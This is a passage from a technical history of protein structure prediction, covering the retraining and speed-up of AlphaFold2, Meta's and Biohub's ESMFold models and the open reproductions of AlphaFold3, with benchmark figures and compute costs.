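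Baidu's version, HelixFold, followed in July 2022. In *HelixFold*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2022) compared it with AlphaFold2 on 87 CASP14 domains and 371 CAMEO targets. HelixFold was slightly behind on most measures and slightly ahead on one, with differences of about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | First report | Hardware | Training time | CASP14 (AlphaFold2) | CAMEO (AlphaFold2) |
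|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-Fold | 8 December 2021 | 128 GPUs | – | lDDT-Cα 82.6, later 86 | – |
| Huawei's model | 14 March 2022 | 128 Ascend 910 | 18 days | TM-score 0.86 (0.86) | lDDT 87.2 (86.8) |
| HelixFold | July 2022 | 128 A100 | 7.5 days | lDDT 79.3 (80.2) | TM-score 0.889 (0.886) |

### Who reported parity first

In documentation copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Uni-Fold*, DP Technology describes Uni-Fold as the first open-source project to reproduce AlphaFold2's training from scratch. The dates support this, since OpenFold's first archived code is three weeks older but was not yet ready for full training. In December 2021, however, Uni-Fold came close to AlphaFold2 but did not match it.

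The earliest dated claim of parity appears to be Huawei's. On 14 March 2022, eight months after DeepMind's paper and fifteen and a half months after the CASP14 result, MindSpore (2022) announced a mean TM-score of 85 (out of 100) on 87 CASP14 targets and called this basically level with AlphaFold2. The team later gave a score of 86 for DeepMind's weights, one point higher. If Huawei's result doesn't count as parity, the date moves to Uni-Fold's claim of 22 April, less than six weeks later. OpenFold's weights came out two months after Uni-Fold's claim.

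Within a year of DeepMind's paper, four teams had retrained AlphaFold2 to about the same accuracy, using frameworks and chips that DeepMind had not used. The paper and inference code were evidently enough for a well-equipped team to reproduce the model.

### Why a small network trains slowly

AlphaFold2 has only one-fourteenth as many parameters as a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, yet one training run took DeepMind 11 days. Part of the explanation is the size of its intermediate results. When the network refines the pair table, it considers every group of three residues, so memory use grows with the cube of the protein's length. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FastFold*, give the formula for one attention step:

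memory = (number of residues)³ × (attention heads) × (bytes per number)

For a fragment of 384 residues, with four heads and two bytes per number, this comes to 384³ × 4 × 2 bytes, or about 450 MB per block and nearly 22 GB over 48 blocks. Training uses these results again when it works backwards through the network to adjust the weights. To fit in memory, AlphaFold2 discards most of them and recalculates them later, which takes extra time. Recycling adds more computation because a training step can run the network up to four times.

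The network also performs many small operations. Wang and colleagues counted 214,606 in one training step, compared with 3,241 for the GPT model. GPUs are fastest at large matrix multiplications. With small operations, they spend much of their time waiting for the main processor to send the next one, or for data to arrive from memory. In *ScaleFold*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2024) found that matrix multiplications and similar arithmetic took only 24% of the time in OpenFold's training code, while operations limited by memory speed took 65%.

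The usual way to speed up training is to add chips and give each one its own examples. AlphaFold2 updates its weights after every batch of 128 proteins, so this method can use at most 128 chips, with one protein on each. Larger batches would allow more chips but make the model less accurate. According to Zhu and colleagues, training fails with batches of more than 256.

### Sharing one protein between chips

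Baidu's engineers first removed overhead without adding hardware, by merging 14 small operations in the attention calculation into one and packing the network's 4,630 separate parameter tables into a few large ones. On 128 A100 GPUs, the time for a step of initial training fell from 13.1 seconds to 5.8.

Using more than 128 chips meant dividing up the work on a single protein. FastFold, which researchers at HPC-AI Technology, the National University of Singapore and other institutions first posted in March 2022, does this by splitting the tables among chips. The network is small, so every chip keeps a full copy. If four chips share a pair table of 384 rows, each takes 96. Attention along a row needs only that row, so the chips can work separately. Before computing attention along the columns, the chips exchange pieces so that each has 96 complete columns. FastFold also overlaps some of this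 communication with other calculations.

Cheng and colleagues projected that full training would take 67 hours, with two GPUs per protein in the initial phase and four in fine-tuning. The initial phase has 78,125 steps of 2.49 seconds, or 54 hours, and fine-tuning has 11,718 steps of 4.15 seconds, or 13.5 hours. They did not report the accuracy of a model trained this way.

Splitting the tables between GPUs works best when the tables are large. In Baidu's tests, splitting each protein between two GPUs sped up fine-tuning by almost half. It slowed down initial training because the fragments are shorter at that stage, so the slices were too small to keep a GPU busy.

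Baidu therefore tried a different division, giving each of the two branches in AlphaFold2's Evoformer blocks its own GPU. In the original block, the branch that updates the pair table has to wait for results from the branch that updates the alignment table. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient AlphaFold2 Training using Parallel Evoformer and Branch Parallelism*, moved this exchange to the end of the block so that both branches can run at the same time. With twice as many GPUs, training became 38.67% faster for Uni-Fold and 36.93% faster for HelixFold.

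This method could not raise the speed much further. The Evoformer takes about 62% of each step in initial training, so even halving its time would raise the speed by only 45%, and there are only two branches to share out. The new arrangement did not seem to hurt accuracy, but the team checked this only in a smaller experiment of 40,000 steps on eight GPUs.

### From seven days to ten hours

ScaleFold, which NVIDIA's engineers presented in 2024, builds on FastFold's method and spreads each protein over eight GPUs. Before the engineers improved the code, using two GPUs per protein made training 1.42 times as fast, four made it 1.57 times as fast, and eight brought no further gain.

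One cause was that GPUs sharing work have to wait for the slowest among them, and about a tenth of the training examples took much longer than the rest to prepare. The standard software delivered examples in a fixed order, so one slow example delayed all the examples after it. ScaleFold takes whichever example is ready and uses the slow one later. The team saw no sign that the changed order affected learning.

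The other main cause was the large number of small operations, a problem that gets worse as each GPU's share of the work shrinks. ScaleFold merges many of them and records the whole sequence once, so that the GPU can replay it without waiting for the main processor. Switching off Python's automatic memory clean-up made training 1.13 times as fast. As the training steps got shorter, the regular accuracy checks grew from 22% to 43% of the total time, so the team moved them to 32 separate GPUs.

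With these changes, Zhu and colleagues completed the initial training phase from scratch in under ten hours on 2,080 H100 GPUs. The model reached an lDDT-Cα of 0.9. They did not fine-tune it or report a CASP14 score, but OpenFold's results suggest that fine-tuning would have added little accuracy.

### The cost in chip-hours

Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, give a better idea of cost than days do. Here are the estimates for a full training run, including fine-tuning:

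| Version | Hardware | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 128 TPU v3 cores | 11.0 | 33,700 (core-hours) |
| OpenFold | 128 A100 | 10.8 | 33,300 |
| HelixFold | 128 A100 | 7.5 | 23,200 |
| Uni-Fold | 128 A100 | 5.8 | 17,800 |
| Uni-Fold, branches in parallel | 256 A100 | 4.2 | 25,700 |
| HelixFold, fastest setting | 256, then 512 A100 | 5.3 | 40,100 |
| FastFold | 256, then 512 A100 | 2.8 | 20,700 |

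All the GPU figures are projections from short timed runs and depend on the code version. Baidu's team made the OpenFold estimate in the table, while Cheng and colleagues estimated 8.4 days on the same number of A100s.

Better software reduced the computing needed for training. By Baidu's timings, Uni-Fold needed little more than half as many GPU-hours as OpenFold on identical hardware. Adding GPUs to finish sooner increased the total GPU-hours. Running Uni-Fold's branches in parallel shortened training by 1.6 days but used 44% more GPU-hours, and HelixFold's fastest setting used 73% more than its ordinary one.

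ScaleFold's ten hours of training on 2,080 GPUs took at most 20,800 chip-hours, since the first 5,000 steps used only 1,056 GPUs. AlphaFold2's first week of training, 168 hours on 128 TPU v3 cores, took about 21,500 core-hours. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so DeepMind used about half as many chip-hours as NVIDIA, on much slower chips. ScaleFold trained in about one-seventeenth of the time, on about sixteen times as many processors, counting each TPU core as one.

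ScaleFold could have used far fewer GPU-hours if it had run more slowly. With one H100 per protein, a step takes 1.80 seconds, so 128 GPUs would finish AlphaFold2's 78,125 initial training steps in about 39 hours, using 5,000 GPU-hours. With eight GPUs per protein, a step takes 0.65 seconds, which is 2.8 times as fast for eight times the hardware. With one GPU per protein, newer chips and better code could therefore have cut training to about a quarter of the GPU-hours that the ten-hour run used.

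### What a laboratory and a company gain

For a university laboratory, the 5,000 GPU-hours matter more than the ten hours. At the illustrative $2 per GPU-hour used earlier, the slower run would cost about $10,000 and the record run up to about $42,000. A single server with eight H100s could finish the initial phase in about 26 days, if the code stayed as efficient when each GPU processed 16 proteins in turn. The Baker laboratory trained RoseTTAFold for about as long in 2021, on eight older GPUs. Three years later, a laboratory could retrain AlphaFold2 in roughly that time on eight GPUs, given equally fast code and ready-made alignments.

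A company with 2,048 H100s can run 16 experiments side by side, on 128 GPUs each, and have all the results in about 39 hours. Running them one after another, with all the GPUs on each, takes about 160 hours. A ten-hour run on all the GPUs is worth its higher price mainly when the company needs one result before it can decide what to try next, since it can start a run in the evening and change the design the following morning.

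## ESMFold and other predictors that replace alignments with a language model

RoseTTAFold, ColabFold and the retrained versions of AlphaFold2 all begin by searching sequence databases for relatives of the protein. In July 2022, twenty months after the CASP14 result, a team at Meta AI led by Alexander Rives presented ESMFold, which skips this step. It needs only the protein's own sequence because it uses a protein language model, a network trained on tens of millions of other sequences. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold2 but less accurate, especially on difficult proteins. Its successor, ESMFold2, came out in May 2026, and its developers reported that it beat DeepMind's AlphaFold3 on some tasks.

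### Learning structure by filling in gaps

ESMFold's language model is ESM-2. Lin, Akin and colleagues, in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, trained it on about 65 million sequences from UniRef, a public catalogue of proteins, without any structures or alignments. The training program hides 15% of the amino acids in each sequence at random. For each hidden position, the network gives a probability to each of the 20 amino acids, and training minimises this loss:

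loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible amino acids)

The sum runs over the hidden positions, and xᵢ is the original amino acid at position i. The loss is low when the network gives those amino acids high probabilities.

The five-sequence alignment shown earlier helps explain why this exercise teaches a network about structure. In that alignment, sequences with W in the fifth column have T in the eighth, and those with M have L. A network that has learned this rule can predict a hidden eighth letter from the fifth. ESM-2 trains on these sequences, or similar ones, separately rather than side by side. It predicts the hidden letter more accurately if its attention links the eighth position to the fifth, so training strengthens links between positions that vary together. Those positions are often in contact, and Lin and colleagues could extract a map of a protein's contacts from the attention patterns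 with a simple linear formula.

The language model therefore supplies much of the same information as an MSA. The review *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* compares the two to different ways of retrieving information. AlphaFold2 looks up a protein's relatives for each prediction, while a language model stores what it learned about them in its parameters.

### Why accuracy tracks perplexity

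Perplexity measures how well the language model predicts a protein's amino acids:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid at position i, and n is the number of positions. If the correct amino acids at three positions get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely amino acids. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1, and one that guesses at random has 20.

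The team trained six sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Perplexity on sequences held out from training fell from 10.45 for the smallest model to 6.37 for the largest. To measure how much each model had learned about structure, the team attached a small network that turns the model's features directly into coordinates. With the largest model, the predicted structures had a mean TM-score of 0.72 on CAMEO targets and 0.55 on CASP14 targets. Predictions for some proteins improved suddenly at a particular model size. The error for one CAMEO protein, 7QQA, dropped from 7.0 to 3.2 Å when the model grew from 35 million to 150 million parameters.

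Across the six models, the correlation between perplexity and TM-score was −1.00 on CAMEO and −0.99 on CASP14. Any two measures that improve steadily with model size would correlate almost perfectly, so comparing different proteins within one model is a better test. For ESMFold, the correlation across proteins was −0.52 on CAMEO and −0.71 on CASP14, so perplexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy on CAMEO and half on CASP14.

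The link makes sense because low perplexity suggests that the model has learned which positions in a protein depend on each other. It learns this most easily for proteins with many relatives in the training data. Fairly small models already predicted the contacts of such proteins well, while predictions for proteins with few relatives were still improving at the largest model sizes.

### From features to coordinates

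ESMFold uses the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 and predicts a structure in four steps:

1. ESM-2 reads the sequence and produces a set of features for each residue.
2. A stack of 48 folding blocks refines these features together with a pair table like AlphaFold2's.
3. A structure module turns the result into atomic coordinates and confidence scores.
4. The network feeds its output back in and repeats the process three times.

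ESMFold's folding blocks are a simplified form of AlphaFold2's Evoformer. The model processes only one sequence, so it needs no attention between the rows of an alignment.

Lin and colleagues tested how much each part mattered in a smaller version with eight folding blocks, which had an lDDT of 0.74 on CAMEO. The score fell to 0.66 without the folding blocks and to 0.58 without the language model.

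On a V100 GPU, ESMFold predicted a protein of 384 residues in 14.2 seconds, six times as fast as a single AlphaFold2 model. For shorter proteins it was up to 60 times as fast. These figures exclude the time AlphaFold2 spends searching for related sequences.

This speed requires a large training run. AI Business' *Meta challenges DeepMind with protein-folding AI model* reported, citing Zeming Lin, that the 3-billion-parameter language model took three weeks to train. The review *Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) describes the approach as moving much of the computing from the alignment search for each protein to training beforehand. That helps anyone who wants to predict millions of structures, but it matters much less to a biologist with a single protein.

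### How close ESMFold came to AlphaFold2

Lin and colleagues compared the models on proteins whose structures came out after the training data ended in May 2020. These are the mean TM-scores:

| Model | CAMEO (194 proteins) | CASP14 (51 proteins) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ESMFold | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| RoseTTAFold | 0.82 | – |

ESMFold did about as well as RoseTTAFold on CAMEO without using an alignment. AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold did far worse than ESMFold when given only a single sequence, though neither was designed to work that way.

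On CASP14, whose organisers choose difficult targets, ESMFold was well behind AlphaFold2. The language model's mean perplexity was 10.0 on these proteins, compared with 5.7 on CAMEO. For the 18 CASP14 proteins with a perplexity below 7, ESMFold's TM-scores were within 0.03 of AlphaFold2's on average. The gap on the other 33 must therefore have averaged about 0.25. On one of these, T1074, the perplexity was 16.6, and ESMFold had a TM-score of 0.64 compared with AlphaFold2's 0.93.

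Users can often tell from ESMFold's confidence scores when it is likely to fail. Where its pLDDT was above 0.7 on CAMEO, its actual lDDT was 0.83, close to AlphaFold2's 0.85.

Hýsková, Maršálková and Šimeček came to a similar conclusion in *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* (2026), an independent test on 1,337 protein chains that entered the PDB between July 2022 and July 2024. They also tested OmegaFold, another predictor based on a language model.

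| Model | Median TM-score | Median GDT_TS | Median RMSD | Poor predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.96 | 94 | 1.30 Å | 8.9% |
| ESMFold | 0.95 | 90 | 1.74 Å | 13.0% |
| OmegaFold | 0.93 | 89 | 1.98 Å | 16.8% |

The medians are close because all three models do well on a typical protein. ESMFold produced about one and a half times as many poor predictions as AlphaFold2, where a poor prediction is one with a TM-score below 0.5, low confidence or a very large error. The comparison covers only chains of up to 400 residues. Some of the proteins had older structures in the PDB that AlphaFold2 may have used as templates, but AlphaFold2 also ran with a reduced set of sequence databases.

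In the same test, ESMFold and OmegaFold had smaller errors on artificial proteins than on natural ones. AlphaFold2 had lower TM-scores on the artificial proteins, which had few relatives to align. It was clearly better on several families of viral proteins, including those of coronaviruses.

Antibodies were another weak point, although a language model might be expected to have an advantage there because the parts that recognise a target change too quickly for related sequences to offer much guidance. On 763 antibodies, *AbTune* found larger errors for ESMFold than those published for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3. In 24.1% of cases, ESMFold placed an antibody's two chains so badly relative to each other that the structure failed the usual standard for an acceptable model.

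### RGN2, OmegaFold and HelixFold-Single

In 2022, Chowdhury and colleagues published RGN2, one of several competitors to ESMFold that also predicted structures using a language model. Lin and colleagues judged that its accuracy was not competitive with methods that use alignments, and noted that, unlike ESMFold, it did not learn to produce a full atomic structure.

OmegaFold appeared at almost the same time as ESMFold and has a similar design. Its language model has 670 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as ESMFold's, yet its median TM-score was only 0.02 lower in the test by Hýsková and colleagues. Baidu, which had retrained AlphaFold2 as HelixFold, also developed a version without alignments, HelixFold-Single. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) groups HelixFold-Single with ESMFold as a model that gets its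 evolutionary information from a language model. Several teams arrived at the same basic design within about a year, which suggests it was a fairly obvious next step once AlphaFold2's folding network was public.

### An atlas of 617 million structures

ESMFold was fast enough for Meta's team to predict structures for metagenomic proteins, the kind in the environmental databases that ColabFold searches. The AlphaFold database left these proteins out. Lin and colleagues presented the ESM Metagenomic Atlas in a revised preprint on 31 October 2022, and Meta AI announced it the next day in *ESM Metagenomic Atlas* (2022). It contained more than 617 million predictions, covering 99% of the sequences in a version of the MGnify database.

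The predictions took two weeks on about 2,000 GPUs, or roughly four GPU-seconds per protein. ColabFold took 94 seconds per protein for the microbe described earlier. At that rate, the same predictions would have taken about eleven months on 2,000 GPUs, although the two runs used different GPUs and proteins.

About 225 million of the predictions, or 36%, had high confidence. In a random sample of these, 12.6% resembled no structure in the PDB. Lin and colleagues estimated from this that the atlas held about 28 million confident predictions unlike any known structure.

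Martin Steinegger, one of ColabFold's developers, initially saw the atlas as a big opportunity to "unravel more of the darkness", as reported in *AlphaFold's new rival* (2022). Sergey Ovchinnikov, another ColabFold developer, wondered about the hundreds of millions of low-confidence predictions, some of which might be of proteins with no fixed structure.

### What Steinegger's group found in the atlas

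Steinegger's group later searched the atlas for new folds. In *Metagenomic-scale analysis of the predicted protein structure universe*, first posted in April 2025, the group combined the atlas with the AlphaFold database and sorted about 820 million structures into clusters, more than 5 million of which had at least two members. They found no new domain folds in ESMFold's predictions, and only one after predicting 2.3 million of the proteins again with AlphaFold2.

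The revised version of the study reports more new folds, but still very few for a collection of this size. The group found 12 in clusters that occurred only in the ESM atlas. It then used ColabFold to re-predict about 45% of the domains that ESMFold had predicted poorly, and found 33 more. So most of the new folds appeared only when AlphaFold2's network, with an alignment, replaced ESMFold.

These findings do not directly contradict the estimate of 28 million unfamiliar structures, because Lin and colleagues compared whole proteins with the PDB, while Steinegger's group looked for new folds in individual domains. Two familiar domains in an unfamiliar arrangement can make a protein look new, and the group found 11,941 previously unseen combinations of domains. It also excluded single-member clusters, which may contain some new folds. Still, ESMFold seems to have been least reliable on the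 unusual proteins that made the atlas interesting. A protein unlike anything in the training data tends to have high perplexity, and the network then has little useful information from its relatives or structure.

### What ESMFold took from AlphaFold2

The ESMFold team developed its own language model. Sal Candido, a team member, says in Benchling's *Behind the Model* that by 2026 the team had been releasing such models for seven years, so the work began before CASP14. But nearly everything that turns the language model's features into a structure came from AlphaFold2 or OpenFold.

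*Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* describes ESMFold's folding blocks as a simplified Evoformer and its structure module as similar to AlphaFold's. ESMFold also uses triangle updates, recycling and AlphaFold2's losses, for which Lin and colleagues cite the OpenFold preprint. ESMFold uses OpenFold's code as well.

AlphaFold2 also produced most of the structures used to train ESMFold, which learned from about 12 million AlphaFold2 predictions and about 325,000 experimental structures. At about a minute per protein, making that many predictions would take 200,000 GPU-hours, four times as much as OpenFold's training run. According to Lin's doctoral thesis, the team had already used a set of 12 million such predictions to train a network that designs a sequence for a given structure.

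The many AlphaFold2 predictions in ESMFold's training data added little to its accuracy. When the team trained a smaller version without them, its lDDT fell by no more than 0.04. ESMFold would therefore have been nearly as accurate if DeepMind had published its paper without releasing the weights. It is much harder to say what the team could have built without the paper, because the team had no comparable folding network of its own.

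### From Meta to Biohub

Rives and several colleagues later moved to a new company, EvolutionaryScale, where they developed ESM3, which handles sequence, structure and function together, and ESM Cambrian (ESMC), the successor to ESM-2. EvolutionaryScale reported in *ESM Cambrian* that ESMC matched or exceeded much larger models of the previous generation.

In late 2025 the team joined Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Rives is now Biohub's head of science. The team released ESMFold2 seven months after the move, according to GEN's *Biohub Releases Protein Biology World Model to Address Disease*, but had started on its language model before the move, at EvolutionaryScale.

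### How ESMFold2 works

Biohub (2026) announced ESMFold2 on 27 May 2026, together with a new atlas and the largest version of ESMC, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. About 156 million of these came from UniRef, 621 million from MGnify and 2 billion from another metagenomic collection, according to *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, Yoo's slides about the team's preprint. Yoo also says that ESM-2's performance levelled off because it had too little data, while ESMC kept improving with more parameters and computing.

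ESMFold2 passes ESMC's features through a stack of folding layers and then, like AlphaFold3, produces coordinates by diffusion. Diffusion starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. According to *Biological molecules as language*, both models can use alignments of related sequences, but ESMFold2 can also process a single molecule directly with a separate network, much as a language model does. Unlike ESMFold, ESMFold2 can predict proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

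An alignment is optional for ESMFold2, but Biohub's documentation recommends one for difficult targets. A faster variant works only from single sequences. The training data came from the PDB and the AlphaFold database, so it again included DeepMind's predictions. The code and weights are free for commercial use.

### Results with and without an alignment

Biohub's main comparison uses FoldBench, a public benchmark of proteins and complexes. A prediction passes if its DockQ score, which measures the accuracy of the contact surface between the two molecules, is high enough. The comparison includes AlphaFold3 and Protenix-v1, an open model of the same type.

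With alignments, ESMFold2 had the highest pass rate of the three, both for complexes of two proteins and for antibodies bound to their targets. Without an alignment, it still did better than AlphaFold3 on the antibody complexes. In its announcement, Biohub does not claim that this was also true for protein pairs in general.

Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports pass rates for antibody complexes of 50% for ESMFold2 with a single sequence, 53% for ESMFold2 with an alignment and 47% for AlphaFold3 with an alignment. The 50% and 47% figures each carry an uncertainty of 2 points, so chance might explain the difference between them. For protein pairs, Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* reports 71% with a single sequence and 77% with an alignment. Tamarind Bio, which offered the model from the day of its release, gives a higher figure for antibody complexes than Neurohive does, at 55%. Pass rates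 also depend on how many structures a model produces before choosing the best one, and ESMFold2 improves considerably with more attempts.

The team also used ESMFold2 to design small proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the designs bound their target, depending on the target. For designs derived from antibodies, the range was 15% to 29%. These laboratory results are stronger evidence that the model is useful than another benchmark would be.

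### The second atlas and what outsiders made of it

The new ESM Atlas has 1.1 billion predicted structures and covers 6.8 billion sequences, most of them metagenomic. That is over 800 million more structures than the AlphaFold database holds, according to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026).

Outside scientists welcomed the release, with some reservations. Gemma Atkinson of Lund University called the atlas "an extraordinary resource for biology". Christine Orengo of University College London thought it could help uncover new folds, but said researchers would first have to evaluate the predictions. Steinegger's biggest question was how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, because the first ESMFold had not been especially good at them. Biohub's results on antibodies and protein pairs don't show how well the new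 model does on such proteins.

Ovchinnikov saw the atlas as a supplement to the AlphaFold database, not a replacement, and found ESMFold2's results on complexes impressive but not very surprising. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, had reported large gains with a private model earlier in the year. Biohub had not compared ESMFold2 directly with some of the strongest open models.

### Whether the bet on language models paid off

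Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a podcast interview with Rives, describes the team's approach as a bet on scale. AlphaFold2 had shown how much a network could gain from alignments, but the team kept working on language models because they believed enough data and computing power would make alignments unnecessary.

ESMFold2 supports a good part of that belief. It can now compete with AlphaFold3 from a single sequence on antibody complexes, where alignments provide the least information. The first ESMFold struggled even with antibodies on their own. According to Yoo's slides, ESMFold2's accuracy on both single proteins and pairs rises with the amount of computing used for the language model, so more scaling may well improve it.

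But alignments still help. Tamarind Bio reports that the single-sequence version fails on 29% of protein pairs, and that adding an alignment reduces this to 23%. One likely reason is that the language model can't store all of its training data. ESMC has about two parameters for every sequence in that data, so it has to keep general patterns and probably loses much of the detail about small families, whereas a database search finds the actual sequences. Better alignments help AlphaFold3 too. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization* describes a program that chooses how to build the alignment for each complex, which improved AlphaFold3's predictions while using about 60% fewer sequences.

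ESMFold2 still depends indirectly on alignments, even when the user provides none. Latent Space points out that the team trained it partly on AlphaFold2's predictions, which makes it in part a distillation of AlphaFold. Only the folding network has this dependence, since the language model, ESMC, learns from sequences alone.

Speed is a weaker argument for language models than it was in 2022, because the GPU search described earlier has cut the wait for a single protein's alignment from many minutes to seconds. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that ESMFold2 is about ten times faster when it works from a single sequence, which is still a great advantage for an atlas of a billion structures.

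Training now takes far more computing. The largest ESMC took 2.37 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*. DeepMind's chips would have performed only about 1.5 × 10²² operations even if they had run at their theoretical top speed for both of AlphaFold2's eleven-day training runs, so the language model needed at least 15 times as much computing as AlphaFold2. An academic group that wanted to match DeepMind would have needed much less computing to retrain AlphaFold2 than to train a model like ESMC, though it can now build on ESMC's published weights.

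In November 2026 two teams taught general-purpose language models to fold proteins. *RumiFold* (2026) leaves a text model's weights unchanged and trains only small added components. It folds proteins about as well as specialised models that also lack a pair table. It did better with the text model's real weights than with shuffled or random ones, so training on text seems to help. *Calpha* (2026) reports a mean TM-score of 0.808 for a similar system on 334 single chains from FoldBench. The original ESMFold, then four years old, scored higher on those chains and on targets from CASP16 (2024), but the two were statistically tied on recent CAMEO targets.

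## AlphaFold3: reproducing a model whose code was withheld

On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold3, which DeepMind had built with Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off. Unlike the AlphaFold2 paper, it came without code or weights, so rivals had to work from the written description. The first of them claimed comparable accuracy less than four months later. But AlphaFold3 stayed ahead of the open models on complexes of antibodies with their targets for about two years.

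### What AlphaFold3 added

AlphaFold3 predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and ligands (small molecules, such as drugs, that bind to a protein), whereas AlphaFold2 predicts only proteins. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced AlphaFold2's structure module, which relied on features specific to amino acids, with a diffusion module that works on the coordinates of individual atoms, as ESMFold2's does. During training, random noise is added to the atom positions of a known structure, and the network learns to recover the true positions. It learns local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from slightly noisy structures and how the whole complex fits together from very noisy ones. AlphaFold3 also relies less on the alignment, which passes through only four small blocks before 48 larger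 ones refine the pair table.

A drawback of diffusion is that the model produces sharply defined structures even where it is very uncertain, so it may predict a compact fold for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. To discourage this, DeepMind added AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, because they usually show such stretches as long, loose loops.

By May 2024 the Baker laboratory had already built a model that could predict much the same kinds of complex as AlphaFold3, but less accurately. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, published in *Science* in 2024, extends RoseTTAFold2 to ligands and nucleic acids but computes coordinates directly, without diffusion. On PoseBusters, a set of protein–ligand structures, it placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position in 42% of cases, according to the review *Beyond rigid docking*. Abramson and colleagues found AlphaFold3 far more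 accurate on the same set. AlphaFold3 also beat Vina, a standard docking program, even though Vina used information from the solved structure and AlphaFold3 used only the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula.

### The paper, the server and the open letter

The AlphaFold3 paper's supplement lists the training settings and describes the algorithms in pseudocode, which a programmer still has to turn into a working program. Instead of releasing the software, DeepMind offered a free web server for non-commercial use. It initially said that the server struck the right balance between access for researchers and commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs.

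In an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues objected that the server allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the AlphaFold3 paper's central claims. They expected that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

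The group submitted the letter on 14 May, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024). By 16 May, more than 650 scientists had endorsed it, and the total eventually passed 1,000, as GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reported. After the first 500 signatures, members of the AlphaFold3 team promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

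DeepMind released AlphaFold3's code on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). The code was for non-commercial use only. Academics who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, according to Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024). *Addendum* (2024), by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, announced the release of the inference code. The release did not include the training code.

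### The first reproductions

Other groups had not waited for the code. By early June 2024, researchers were already aiming to build fully accessible versions, Callaway reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* (2024). These are the main ones:

| Model | Date | Months after AlphaFold3's paper | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | 30 August 2024 | 4 | non-commercial |
| Chai-1 | October 2024 | 5 | restricted at first |
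| Boltz-1 | 19 November 2024 | 6 | MIT |
| Protenix | 8 January 2025 | 8 | Apache 2.0 |
| RosettaFold-3 | August 2025 | 15 | BSD |
| OpenFold3, first preview | 28 October 2025 | 18 | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenFold3, second preview | March 2026 | 22 | Apache 2.0 |

The MIT, Apache and BSD licences all allow commercial use. The dates for Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix are those of their preprints.

Baidu's PaddleHelix team was first, with *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2024). The team worked from DeepMind's paper and its own earlier models, including its retraining of AlphaFold2. It rated HelixFold3 as comparable in accuracy to AlphaFold3 on ligands, nucleic acids and proteins. At the time, it could compare its model only with DeepMind's published results or predictions from the restricted server, so this was weaker evidence that the models matched than the retrainings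 of AlphaFold2 had provided.

Chai Discovery, an American start-up, developed Chai-1. The model can use laboratory data, such as mass spectrometry results, to guide a prediction. In the Boltz-1 paper's tests, Chai-1, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 performed about equally well.

ByteDance followed with Protenix in January 2025 and has improved it several times since. RosettaFold-3 is the Baker laboratory's next model after RoseTTAFold All-Atom. In *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3*, Corley, Mathis and colleagues claim only that it narrows the gap between AlphaFold3 and earlier open models. One improvement is in chirality, the difference between a molecule and its mirror image, which can decide whether a drug works. AlphaFold3 got the chirality wrong in 4.4% of its PoseBusters predictions. The laboratory released the model's training data along with the code and weights.

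### Boltz-1 and what it reused

Boltz-1 shows most clearly how much the earlier work on AlphaFold2 helped. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe the model in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2025). They began by reproducing the architecture from AlphaFold3's supplement, and they built the alignments with ColabFold's search program. In the first 53,000 of 68,000 training steps, half of the examples came from OpenFold's set of about 270,000 structures predicted with DeepMind's AlphaFold2 weights. The team also took a memory-saving technique from OpenFold.

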